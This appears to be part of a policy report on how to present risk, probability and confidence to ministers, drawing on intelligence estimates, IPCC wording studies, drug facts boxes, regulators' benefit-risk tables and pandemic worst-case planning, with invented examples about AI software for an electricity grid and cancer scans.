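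Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use an election to illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence. An analyst may give a candidate a 50 percent chance because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because she knows nothing about it. The paper also separates three things that officials tend to lump together as confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how far new information could shift the estimate. In an experiment with national security officials, each of the three separately affected how the officials judged a proposed action.

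A 2007 case shows that the confidence attached to a judgement, and not only its likelihood, can decide a policy question. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. By his own account, Hayden said that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but he could offer that judgement only "with low confidence" because analysts could not find the programme's other parts. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that the United States would not strike.

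In standard decision theory, a choice that cannot wait should depend on the probability, not the quality of the evidence behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that many people think a government needs solid evidence before it harms anyone. With a new technology, this principle favours whichever side does not have to prove its case. A minister who wants solid evidence of danger will approve a little-tested system, while one who wants solid evidence of safety will hold it back. Thiokol's engineers lost their argument the night before the Challenger launch partly because the burden of proof had shifted to them.

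### Words with and without numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also uses a fixed scale. "Very likely" means a chance above 90 percent, "unlikely" means below 33 percent, and "very unlikely" means below 10 percent. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues published a test of whether the public understands these terms. Budescu summarises the results in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016).

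Almost 11,000 people in 24 countries, answering in 17 languages, read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. One group saw the IPCC's usual format, with only words in the sentences and a table that translates them into numbers. The other group also saw the numbers inside each sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every country studied, people took phrases such as "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public interpreted "very unlikely" as a 41 percent chance, on average. That average may combine answers near 10 percent with answers near 90 percent from people who missed the negative.

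When the numbers appeared beside the words, people gave answers closer to the official ranges and distinguished better between the terms. Their interpretations also became more alike across languages. This would help in an international briefing, since *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did. Some participants may simply have copied the number in front of them, but in a briefing even that is better than a wrong guess. The translation table helped far less, which suggests that a glossary at the back of a report is a poor substitute for a number in the sentence.

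The scale itself may also contribute to misreading. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built new scales from the meanings people already give to the words. Readers understood these better than the scales of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence. With definitions derived from American answers, about 40 percent of British and Australian readings fell within the intended range, still a minority but more than the 26 percent with the IPCC's definitions. However, the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were wider and so gave the reader less information.

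N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no reason to change the wording. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote his reply that policymakers from 195 countries had attended a launch and none had "raised any serious objection" to the wording. But people who misread a phrase seldom realize it, and Kent's board had raised no objection either.

### What numbers do to readers and writers

Budescu's participants were members of the public who had no decision to make. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numerical probabilities create a false sense of rigour that makes leaders reckless. Their participants were 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public.

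In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers, and special forces had planned a rescue. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound and that a rescue was "very likely" to succeed if they were there. Others read 65 percent and 80 percent instead.

Stating likelihoods in numbers rather than words made a group of 199 officials more cautious. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers also made the public more cautious. Another 208 officials, at the National War College, read several scenarios and showed no significant difference in support overall. Numbers did not consistently make any group more willing to act.

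Friedman and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that the two versions did not describe the same risk. A review they cite of how people normally use these words puts "likely" at 69 percent, "very likely" at 85 and "unlikely" at 16. The chance of getting the hostages out alive is the chance that they are there multiplied by the chance of success if they are:

in the numerical version: 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

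with the words in their usual sense: 0.69 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59

The gap was much wider for the danger to civilians. The verbal version described the raid as "unlikely" to kill or wound bystanders, while the numerical version gave a 35 percent chance. An official who wrote "unlikely" for a 35 percent risk would be following the American rules, but many readers would assume the risk was half that.

Using numbers had a drawback when officials had to produce estimates themselves. Participants judged the chances of 35 statements about world affairs, either in percentages or by choosing from seven phrases. The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the truth, known as a Brier score, so lower scores are better. If a statement is false, an answer of 80 percent scores 0.8² = 0.64 and one of 95 percent scores about 0.90.

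Officials who used percentages scored 14 percent worse on average than those who used words, because they gave more answers near 0 and 100. The gap was between 6 and 11 percent when the words were scored in other ways. Most of the difference came from the weakest forecasters, and it was not significant among the better half. Numbers therefore seem to help the reader of a briefing, provided that somebody has checked how well the writer estimates.

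In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed about 63,000 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries, all NATO members or partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true less than 60 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. If officials judge technical risks the same way, a harm they put at one in ten may be closer to one in three.

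Officials were still overconfident when they expressed likelihood in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, while statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. The two phrases express equal certainty, so officials seem more prone to believe false claims than to reject true ones. Friedman confirmed this by reversing questions. Some officials judged the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Across 280 such questions, the two averages added up to 110 percent, when they should not have exceeded 100. A minister who asks only "How likely is this to work?" may therefore get a more optimistic answer than one who also asks how likely it is to fail.

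Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about this overconfidence did better, with an average Brier score of 0.274 instead of 0.291. They would still have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question, which scores 0.250.

These were quick answers to a survey, and formal reports may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the forecasts too cautious. None of these experiments tested elected politicians, so we can only guess how they respond to likelihoods stated in words or numbers in a briefing.

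### Abbottabad and the coin toss

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden, the leader of Al Qaeda, might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a meeting at which his advisers estimated the probability that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team said 95 percent, the agency's Michael Morell said 60, most people were at about 80, and some were as low as 30 or 40.

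Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50-50. After the raid, he told a television interviewer it had been "a 55-45 situation", according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he could have drawn a better figure from what he heard. If estimates of 40 and 80 percent are equally believable, the chance for the purpose of a decision is the average:

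½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60

The five figures from the meeting, 95, 80, 60, 40 and 30, average 61 percent. The average would be higher if each adviser counted once, since most estimated about 80 percent. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that 50-50 gave most weight to the least credible estimates. He would have told the president one weighted average and, separately, how much confidence the advisers had in it.

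John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* argues that by "50-50" Obama meant that he did not know whether bin Laden was there and had to decide anyway, not that he was estimating a probability. Obama's complaint about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" supports Kay's reading. The television remark could support either side, because Obama immediately added that nobody could be definite.

Unlike NASA's top managers before the Challenger launch in 1986, President Obama had heard his advisers' doubts, but he did not find them usable. He still approved the raid, but the problem could have mattered if he had wanted, say, a two-in-three chance that bin Laden was in the compound before sending troops into another country. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show which adviser had the best estimate, because even things with a 30 percent chance sometimes happen.

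### Ranges, motives and blame

An adviser can also state uncertainty as a range, such as a 1 to 9 percent chance of an accident. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people differ widely in where they think the true value lies within a range, depending partly on what they want to believe. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reported two later experiments in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought likely. Skill with numbers did not explain the effect.

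A range could therefore leave a cabinet as divided as before. In the hypothetical project from the start of this report, which would gain 100 or lose 3,000, approval makes sense only if the chance of loss is below about 3.2 percent. A minister who likes the project could read "1 to 9 percent" as about 2 percent and approve it, while an opponent could read it as about 8 percent and refuse, both citing the same line of the briefing.

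The bias shrank when Dieckmann and colleagues made the correct interpretation clear. An adviser could do this by writing "most likely about 5 percent, and probably between 1 and 9". A minister with variance neglect might still pay little attention to the range, but would at least know that about 5 percent is the most likely figure.

In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) found that people who looked back on mock forecasts, knowing what had happened, tended to find the source more credible and less to blame when it had given a range instead of a single figure. This gives little support to the worry officials may have that admitting doubt will lose them a minister's trust. In one of the three studies, though, people thought a range more useful when the probability was high and a single figure more useful when it was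 low, as it is in warnings of rare accidents.

The finding about blame also gives advisers a selfish reason to widen their ranges, since a forecast of "1 to 60 percent" is unlikely to embarrass them, even though it will rarely help a minister.

### One caveat, rewritten

Suppose that a government is about to let AI software manage a regional electricity grid for ten years, which would save £14 million. All the details here are invented. The briefing says:

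> There is a possibility that the system may behave unexpectedly in unusual conditions, with potentially serious consequences.

Nobody could disagree with this sentence or use it to make a decision. The engineers might instead write:

> We think it unlikely (a 26 percent chance) that the software will wrongly cut power to more than 100,000 homes for over an hour during the ten-year contract. One such failure would cost about £40 million and endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have tested the software only on simulated winters. A six-month supervised trial would cost £1 million and would probably move the estimate to about 10 percent or about 42 percent, each equally likely.

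The new version names an event that everyone could recognise if it happened. It also gives a period, without which the probability means little. The engineers' figure comes from a 3 percent chance of failure each year, assuming that the years are alike and independent:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

"Three percent" and "26 percent" describe the same software, but the minister is signing a ten-year contract and needs the second.

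The number appears beside the word, as Budescu recommends, because many readers would take "unlikely" alone to mean a smaller risk. A separate paragraph gives the level of confidence, the reason for it, and a way to raise it. Including a way to raise it follows advice from PHIA, the office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment, that analysts should point out what would change their level of uncertainty.

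This last part can change the decision. Counting only money, and at most one failure, going ahead now is worth on average:

14 − 0.26 × 40 = £3.6 million

If the government runs the trial first, it can go ahead when the estimate falls to 10 percent, for an average gain of 14 − 4 = £10 million. It can cancel when the estimate rises to 42 percent, since going ahead would then lose 16.8 − 14 = £2.8 million on average. After paying for the trial, the plan is worth:

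½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = £4 million

The trial is slightly better, even without considering the people on medical equipment. If the engineers had based the same 26 percent on years of real operation, a trial would waste £1 million because they would learn almost nothing from it. The minister could not tell from the likelihood alone which situation she was in.

Sometimes engineers cannot justify even a rough number. For such cases, Kent advised writing "possible" with no adjective. Engineers can still describe the event, its consequences and the test that would produce an estimate.

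A clear number also carries a risk, because somebody may copy "26 percent" into the next summary and leave out "low confidence". Kent's office once had to produce tables of figures based largely on assumptions, and feared that readers would separate them from the written warning. It printed a notice in red across the tables, telling readers not to use them without the full cautionary text.

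## Layouts and procedures that keep the risk in view

Like Kent's office with its red notice, other organisations have tried to protect caveats by fixing a document's layout or the rules for writing it. Researchers have tested a few of these formats in randomised trials, mostly with patients and the public. The others are supported only by argument and one or two cases.

### Benefits and harms in one table

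Suppose that a health minister is deciding whether software should replace one of the two doctors who read each cancer scan. All the figures are invented. The manufacturer's briefing says that the software reduces missed cancers by 25 percent, that one more healthy patient in 250 has an unnecessary biopsy, and that delays to urgent results rise by 0.05 percentage points. Each claim is true, but each uses a different scale, and the benefit has the one that sounds biggest. A benefit-risk table gives all three the same denominator:

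| Expected number per 10,000 patients | Two doctors | One doctor and the software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | 15 | Two large trials |
| Unnecessary biopsies | 100 | 140 | Two large trials |
| Urgent results delayed over a week | 2 | 7 | One hospital, six months |

The minister can now see that the software would find five more cancers but lead to 40 more unnecessary biopsies and five more delayed results, and that the figure for delays is the least certain. The table should make staff less likely to leave out a harm, because an empty row is easier to notice than a missing sentence. It should also make her less likely to misjudge a harm because of its units. She still has to decide whether finding five more cancers is worth 40 more unnecessary biopsies.

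Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School designed a table like this for prescription drugs, called the drug facts box, and published two randomised trials of it in 2009. Wiencke describes both in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with either facts boxes or the standard small print. Seventy percent of those with the boxes recognised that one drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8 percent of those with the small print. In the other trial, 72 percent of people with the box correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9 percent without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

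The box also changed which drug people chose. Woloshin said in WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* that 68 percent of people chose the better drug with the box and about 30 percent without it.

These gaps are huge partly because the advertisements gave no data on how well the drugs worked, so the trials compared people who had the numbers with people who did not. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) tested the effect of layout alone. In that study, 2,305 British adults received the same facts about a treatment, either in a table or in a short text. People with the table answered 79.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 69.7 percent for people with the text. The table seemed to help at every level of education. Six weeks later the two groups remembered almost equally little, at 30 and 28 percent.

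Earlier comparisons were less favourable to tables. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, found three studies that compared tables with text. One favoured the table and two found no difference. Most of the gain in 2009 therefore probably came from supplying the numbers at all.

In Brick and colleagues' study, the table did not change what participants would recommend to a relative. About 63 percent favoured treatment after reading the table and 61 percent after reading the text. The researchers had deliberately chosen treatments with no clear best option, antibiotics for ear infections and flu vaccine for older people. One of the heartburn drugs, by contrast, was plainly better than the other. A table seems to change decisions when it reveals a clearly better option, and most technologies that ministers are briefed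 on have no such option.

### What drug regulators do

In 2010 Congress asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs in the United States, whether advertisements should carry standard numerical summaries of a drug's benefits and risks. FDA's *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* explains why the agency decided against requiring them. Its own studies suggested that numbers help people recall a drug's benefits and risks, but in one study the numbers did not change how people saw the drug or whether they intended to take it.

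The agency's main objection was practical. Eight of its medical officers had tried writing facts boxes in a pilot project. They liked the idea but struggled with drugs that had several uses or many trials. At a 2011 meeting, one outside adviser asked, "How do you decide which factors go in that box?" Another preferred a sentence or two of prose where studies conflicted. Both problems are worse for AI, because a general-purpose model has more uses than any drug and few comparable trials. Officials could write a sensible table for a specific use, such as software that reads scans, but could hardly write one for AI as a whole.

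The FDA uses a table with more words and fewer numbers for its own decisions. Its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a framework with four rows: the disease, the current treatments, the drug's benefit, and its risks and how to manage them. Each row has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons, and an overall judgement follows the rows. Reviewers have included the framework in the drug centre's decision memos since 2015.

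This layout directly counters uncertainty absorption because it lists each conclusion next to the doubts about it. The row on current treatments also requires reviewers to describe the alternatives. With a similar row, Truman might have seen the proposed test ban.

The European Medicines Agency developed an "effects table" in a 2009–2011 project. The table lists a drug's main favourable and unfavourable effects. For each effect, it gives results for patients who did and did not take the drug and notes the uncertainty. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* describes the checklist behind the table. Reviewers define the problem, their objectives and the alternatives, then set out the consequences and trade-offs and consider how uncertainty would change the balance.

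Neither agency seems to have tested in a trial whether its table improves decisions. A well-organised comparison can still end in a disputed choice, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, the drug's facts box shows no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning when its two main trials are combined. The box also lists serious harms, including swelling or bleeding in the brain. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it cleared a protein from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Officials knew about the harms, so the dispute was about how to weigh them.

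Regulators are also unusually well placed to use such tables because they are specialists judging one product for stated uses, with data from trials designed for the purpose. According to a review cited by Brick and colleagues, policy choices are harder to summarise because their effects are broad, differ between people, come in different units, may take decades to appear, and are very uncertain.

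The closest test in government suggests that officials do not use every part of a table. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed pairs of tables describing imaginary programmes to 1,713 American local government employees, only 2.5 percent of them elected, and asked which programme they would recommend. Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Replacing a focus group with a randomised experiment raised the likelihood of a recommendation by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, and increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 raised it by 3.2 points.

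Large effects also made the evidence look more trustworthy, although nothing else in the table had changed. A minister with the table on cancer scans might therefore give little thought to its last column. Participants were also over ten points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change, like the manufacturer's "25 percent", than as a change in percentage points.

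Length seems to matter less than research on dilution might suggest. In pilot studies, Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 rows and tables with more than 20. But those rows described programmes in general rather than listing harms, and only 0.7 percent of the employees the researchers emailed took part in the main study.

### Comparing options and doing the arithmetic

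A reader can understand every number and still respond too little to its size. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 mostly senior US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would fund each of several imaginary programmes. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, the result and how long it lasted. Suppose that a programme reaches a million people for one year, persuades an extra 10 percent of them to take a first step, and that one in 100 of those people then gets the final benefit. Its impact is:

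1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years

If officials valued programmes in proportion to their impact, one with ten times the impact would be worth ten times as much to them. The measure of this is elasticity, which would then equal 1. Toma and Bell found an elasticity of 0.33, so a tenfold improvement made a programme worth only about twice as much:

10^0.33 ≈ 2.1

They tested two decision aids. The first showed two versions of a programme side by side on the screen. It raised the elasticity by 0.26, so a tenfold improvement was worth about 3.9 times as much. The second, an "impact calculator", showed the yearly cost per person helped beside each possible price. For the programme above, it would show $3,000 beside a price of $3 million. This aid raised the elasticity by 0.20, so a tenfold improvement was worth about 3.4 times as much.

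The calculator gave officials only information they could have worked out themselves, so at least part of the original insensitivity came from the difficulty of the task. Both aids worked mainly by lowering the amounts officials offered for weak programmes, which is encouraging for anyone worried about oversold technologies. However, officials who had used an aid did no better on later programmes without one, so staff would have to include it in every briefing. In a parallel experiment with 500 members of the public, the two aids worked better together than separately.

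None of the programmes carried a risk. Staff could build a similar calculator for harm, showing the expected number of people hurt each year under each option, but nobody has tested whether it would make officials more sensitive to danger. It would also show a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people as ten deaths a year, the same as a hazard that reliably kills ten. A minister may reasonably fear the possible accident much more, so the chance and the size of the harm need to appear separately.

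### Summaries that governments approve

Many caveats disappear when somebody shortens a long report, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a procedure for that step. Scientists draft a Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates then meet for several days to approve it line by line, by consensus, while the scientists check that each statement agrees with the full report. No press officer or private secretary can quietly change the text afterwards, and a government that has approved a warning cannot easily claim that it was not warned.

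The drawback is that any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates could not agree on how to present emissions by groups of countries, and removed figures that classified countries by income. Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained publicly that governments had also cut most of the text on international cooperation. He suggested that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. The deleted material remained in the full report, but few ministers would look for it there.

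Such deletions are not typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53 percent. The text shrank mainly where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. Approval therefore tends to add detail and qualifications, but does so least reliably when a government has a strong reason to object.

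Approved wording can also be hard to understand, as the public's misreading of "very unlikely" showed. And the procedure would be too slow for a technology that changes every few months, since the panel's main reports come out every six or seven years.

The governments behind the International AI Safety Report gave up the power to approve its text. Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

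The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes no specific policy recommendations, according to an Australian government page of the same name from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report is only partly a mixed briefing, because it acknowledges AI's "immense potential benefits" but concentrates on risks and ways to reduce them, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This focus keeps the promise from crowding out the danger, but a minister has to find information about the benefits elsewhere and weigh them against the risks alone.

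No government approves the text, so none can delete a warning from it. This also means that no government has committed itself to the warnings, and a president can say that the dangers will never happen without contradicting anything his government has signed.

There is some evidence that governments have used the series. The British minister Peter Kyle cited it in his Munich speech, and Australia's industry department publicised the 2026 edition. According to a press release carried by Vietnam Investment Review (2026), the findings were meant to inform discussions at the AI Impact Summit. These examples show that the warnings reached governments and that Kyle repeated one, but not that the report changed any decision.

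### Dissent beside the claim it disputes

Experts who have to agree on a summary may look for wording that hides their disagreement. In American intelligence estimates, a dissenting agency can record its view, traditionally in a footnote, but a busy reader can miss it. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's analysts called the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Senate committee that investigated the estimate found that an editing mistake had put this dissent in a section on aluminium tubes, about 60 pages away from the claim.

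After Iraq, the agencies began to put dissents in the main text, next to the judgement in dispute. Their 2021 public summary on the origins of Covid-19 is an example. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first infection probably came from an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it probably came from a laboratory incident, and analysts at three others could not choose. A president who read only the first page would know that the experts disagreed and how sure each side was.

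Placing dissent in the main text prevents a false impression of agreement, but it doesn't tell the reader whom to believe. A leader can still pick the agency with the convenient answer, or mention only one side in public, as President Bush did with the aluminium tubes. The case for the reform rests on one very damaging failure, and no experiment seems to have compared the two placements with real decision-makers.

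### The reasonable worst case

British emergency planners write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each major risk. It describes the worst emergency they consider plausible and gives hospitals and councils something definite to prepare for. The format records how large the harm could be, which is the part of Southwood's warning about BSE that the government lost.

Covid-19 tested the method severely. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, examined how the country had prepared in the years before the pandemic. Planners had written an influenza scenario with as many as 820,000 deaths in its 2019 version, but in their separate scenario for a new infectious disease they expected deaths only in the low hundreds. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* quotes the report's conclusion that "too much reliance was placed on a single scenario".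 Planners also concentrated on coping with the deaths and gave too little attention to preventing them.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios rather than relying on single worst cases. That would help when planners have imagined a danger incorrectly, but it would help less with the problem of early 2020, when ministers had been given the right scenario.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of the population, more than 50 million people, could be infected in the reasonable worst case, with very significant loss of life. The governments still failed to act with enough urgency, and the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month". The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that the inquiry blamed Prime Minister Boris Johnson's optimism that the virus would amount to nothing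 and his attention to other priorities. Misleading reassurances from the cabinet and the health department made this worse.

The caveat had arrived with a number, but a worst case usually comes without a probability, so the reader has to estimate one. British leaders had some reason to estimate a low one. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and fewer than 500 people in Britain died. The worst case was not a forecast, so the low death toll did not prove the planners wrong, but a minister who remembered it could easily have treated the next worst case as routine pessimism.

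A set of scenarios would be more useful if each included a rough likelihood and showed the outcomes with and without early action. Ministers might then plan for the middle scenario simply because it is in the middle. We don't know whether they would, since the inquiry's remedy comes from its study of one disaster.

### Memos instead of slides

Tufte blamed the Columbia slide partly on its format, because bullet points let a writer avoid explaining how one claim relates to another. On a slide about the invented electricity grid, "saves £14 million" and "possible failures in unusual conditions" could appear as separate points of equal weight. Someone writing a paragraph would have to explain how they relate, and would probably admit that a single failure could cost more than the saving.

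Amazon is the best-known organisation to have acted on this argument. In 2004 its founder, Jeff Bezos, banned slide presentations from meetings of senior executives. Staff instead write memos of up to six pages, which everyone reads in silence at the start of the meeting. The silent reading may matter as much as the prose. A rule like Amazon's would at least have put the analysis of the hydrogen bomb in front of Truman.

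A successful company's habit is weak evidence about government, and a writer can bury a doubt in the fourth paragraph of a memo as easily as on the last line of a slide. In Brick and colleagues' study, participants also understood numbers better from a table than from well-written text. A memo can combine the strengths of both by using prose to explain why a risk exists and what it depends on, and a small table to show how likely and how large it is.

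### How strong the evidence is

| Format | Loss it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drug facts box | Missing or mismatched numbers | Strong for patients' and the public's understanding, mixed for their choices, untested on politicians |
| Regulators' frameworks and effects tables | Conclusions separated from doubts and alternatives | Long use by specialists, no known trial of decisions |
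| Side-by-side comparison and impact calculator | Too little response to the size of an effect | One good experiment with officials, on benefits only |
| Line-by-line approval | Distortion in the summary, and later denial | Studies of how the text changes, none of its effect on decisions |
| Independent AI safety report | Deletion by governments, or crowding out by benefits | Ministers and departments cite it, no known change in a decision |
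| Dissent in the main text | False agreement among experts | Case histories |
| Reasonable worst case | A small chance reported without its size | A public inquiry found that leaders knew it and did not act in time |
| Prose memo | Missing links between a benefit and its conditions | Argument and one company's practice |

All of these formats depend on what the writer puts into them. If Edward Teller had filled in a benefit-risk table for the X-ray laser, the risk row would probably have contained nothing alarming. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug until the manufacturer hands over its trial data. A minister briefed on a new technology often has no such power and has to fill in the table with whatever the technology's promoters choose to disclose.
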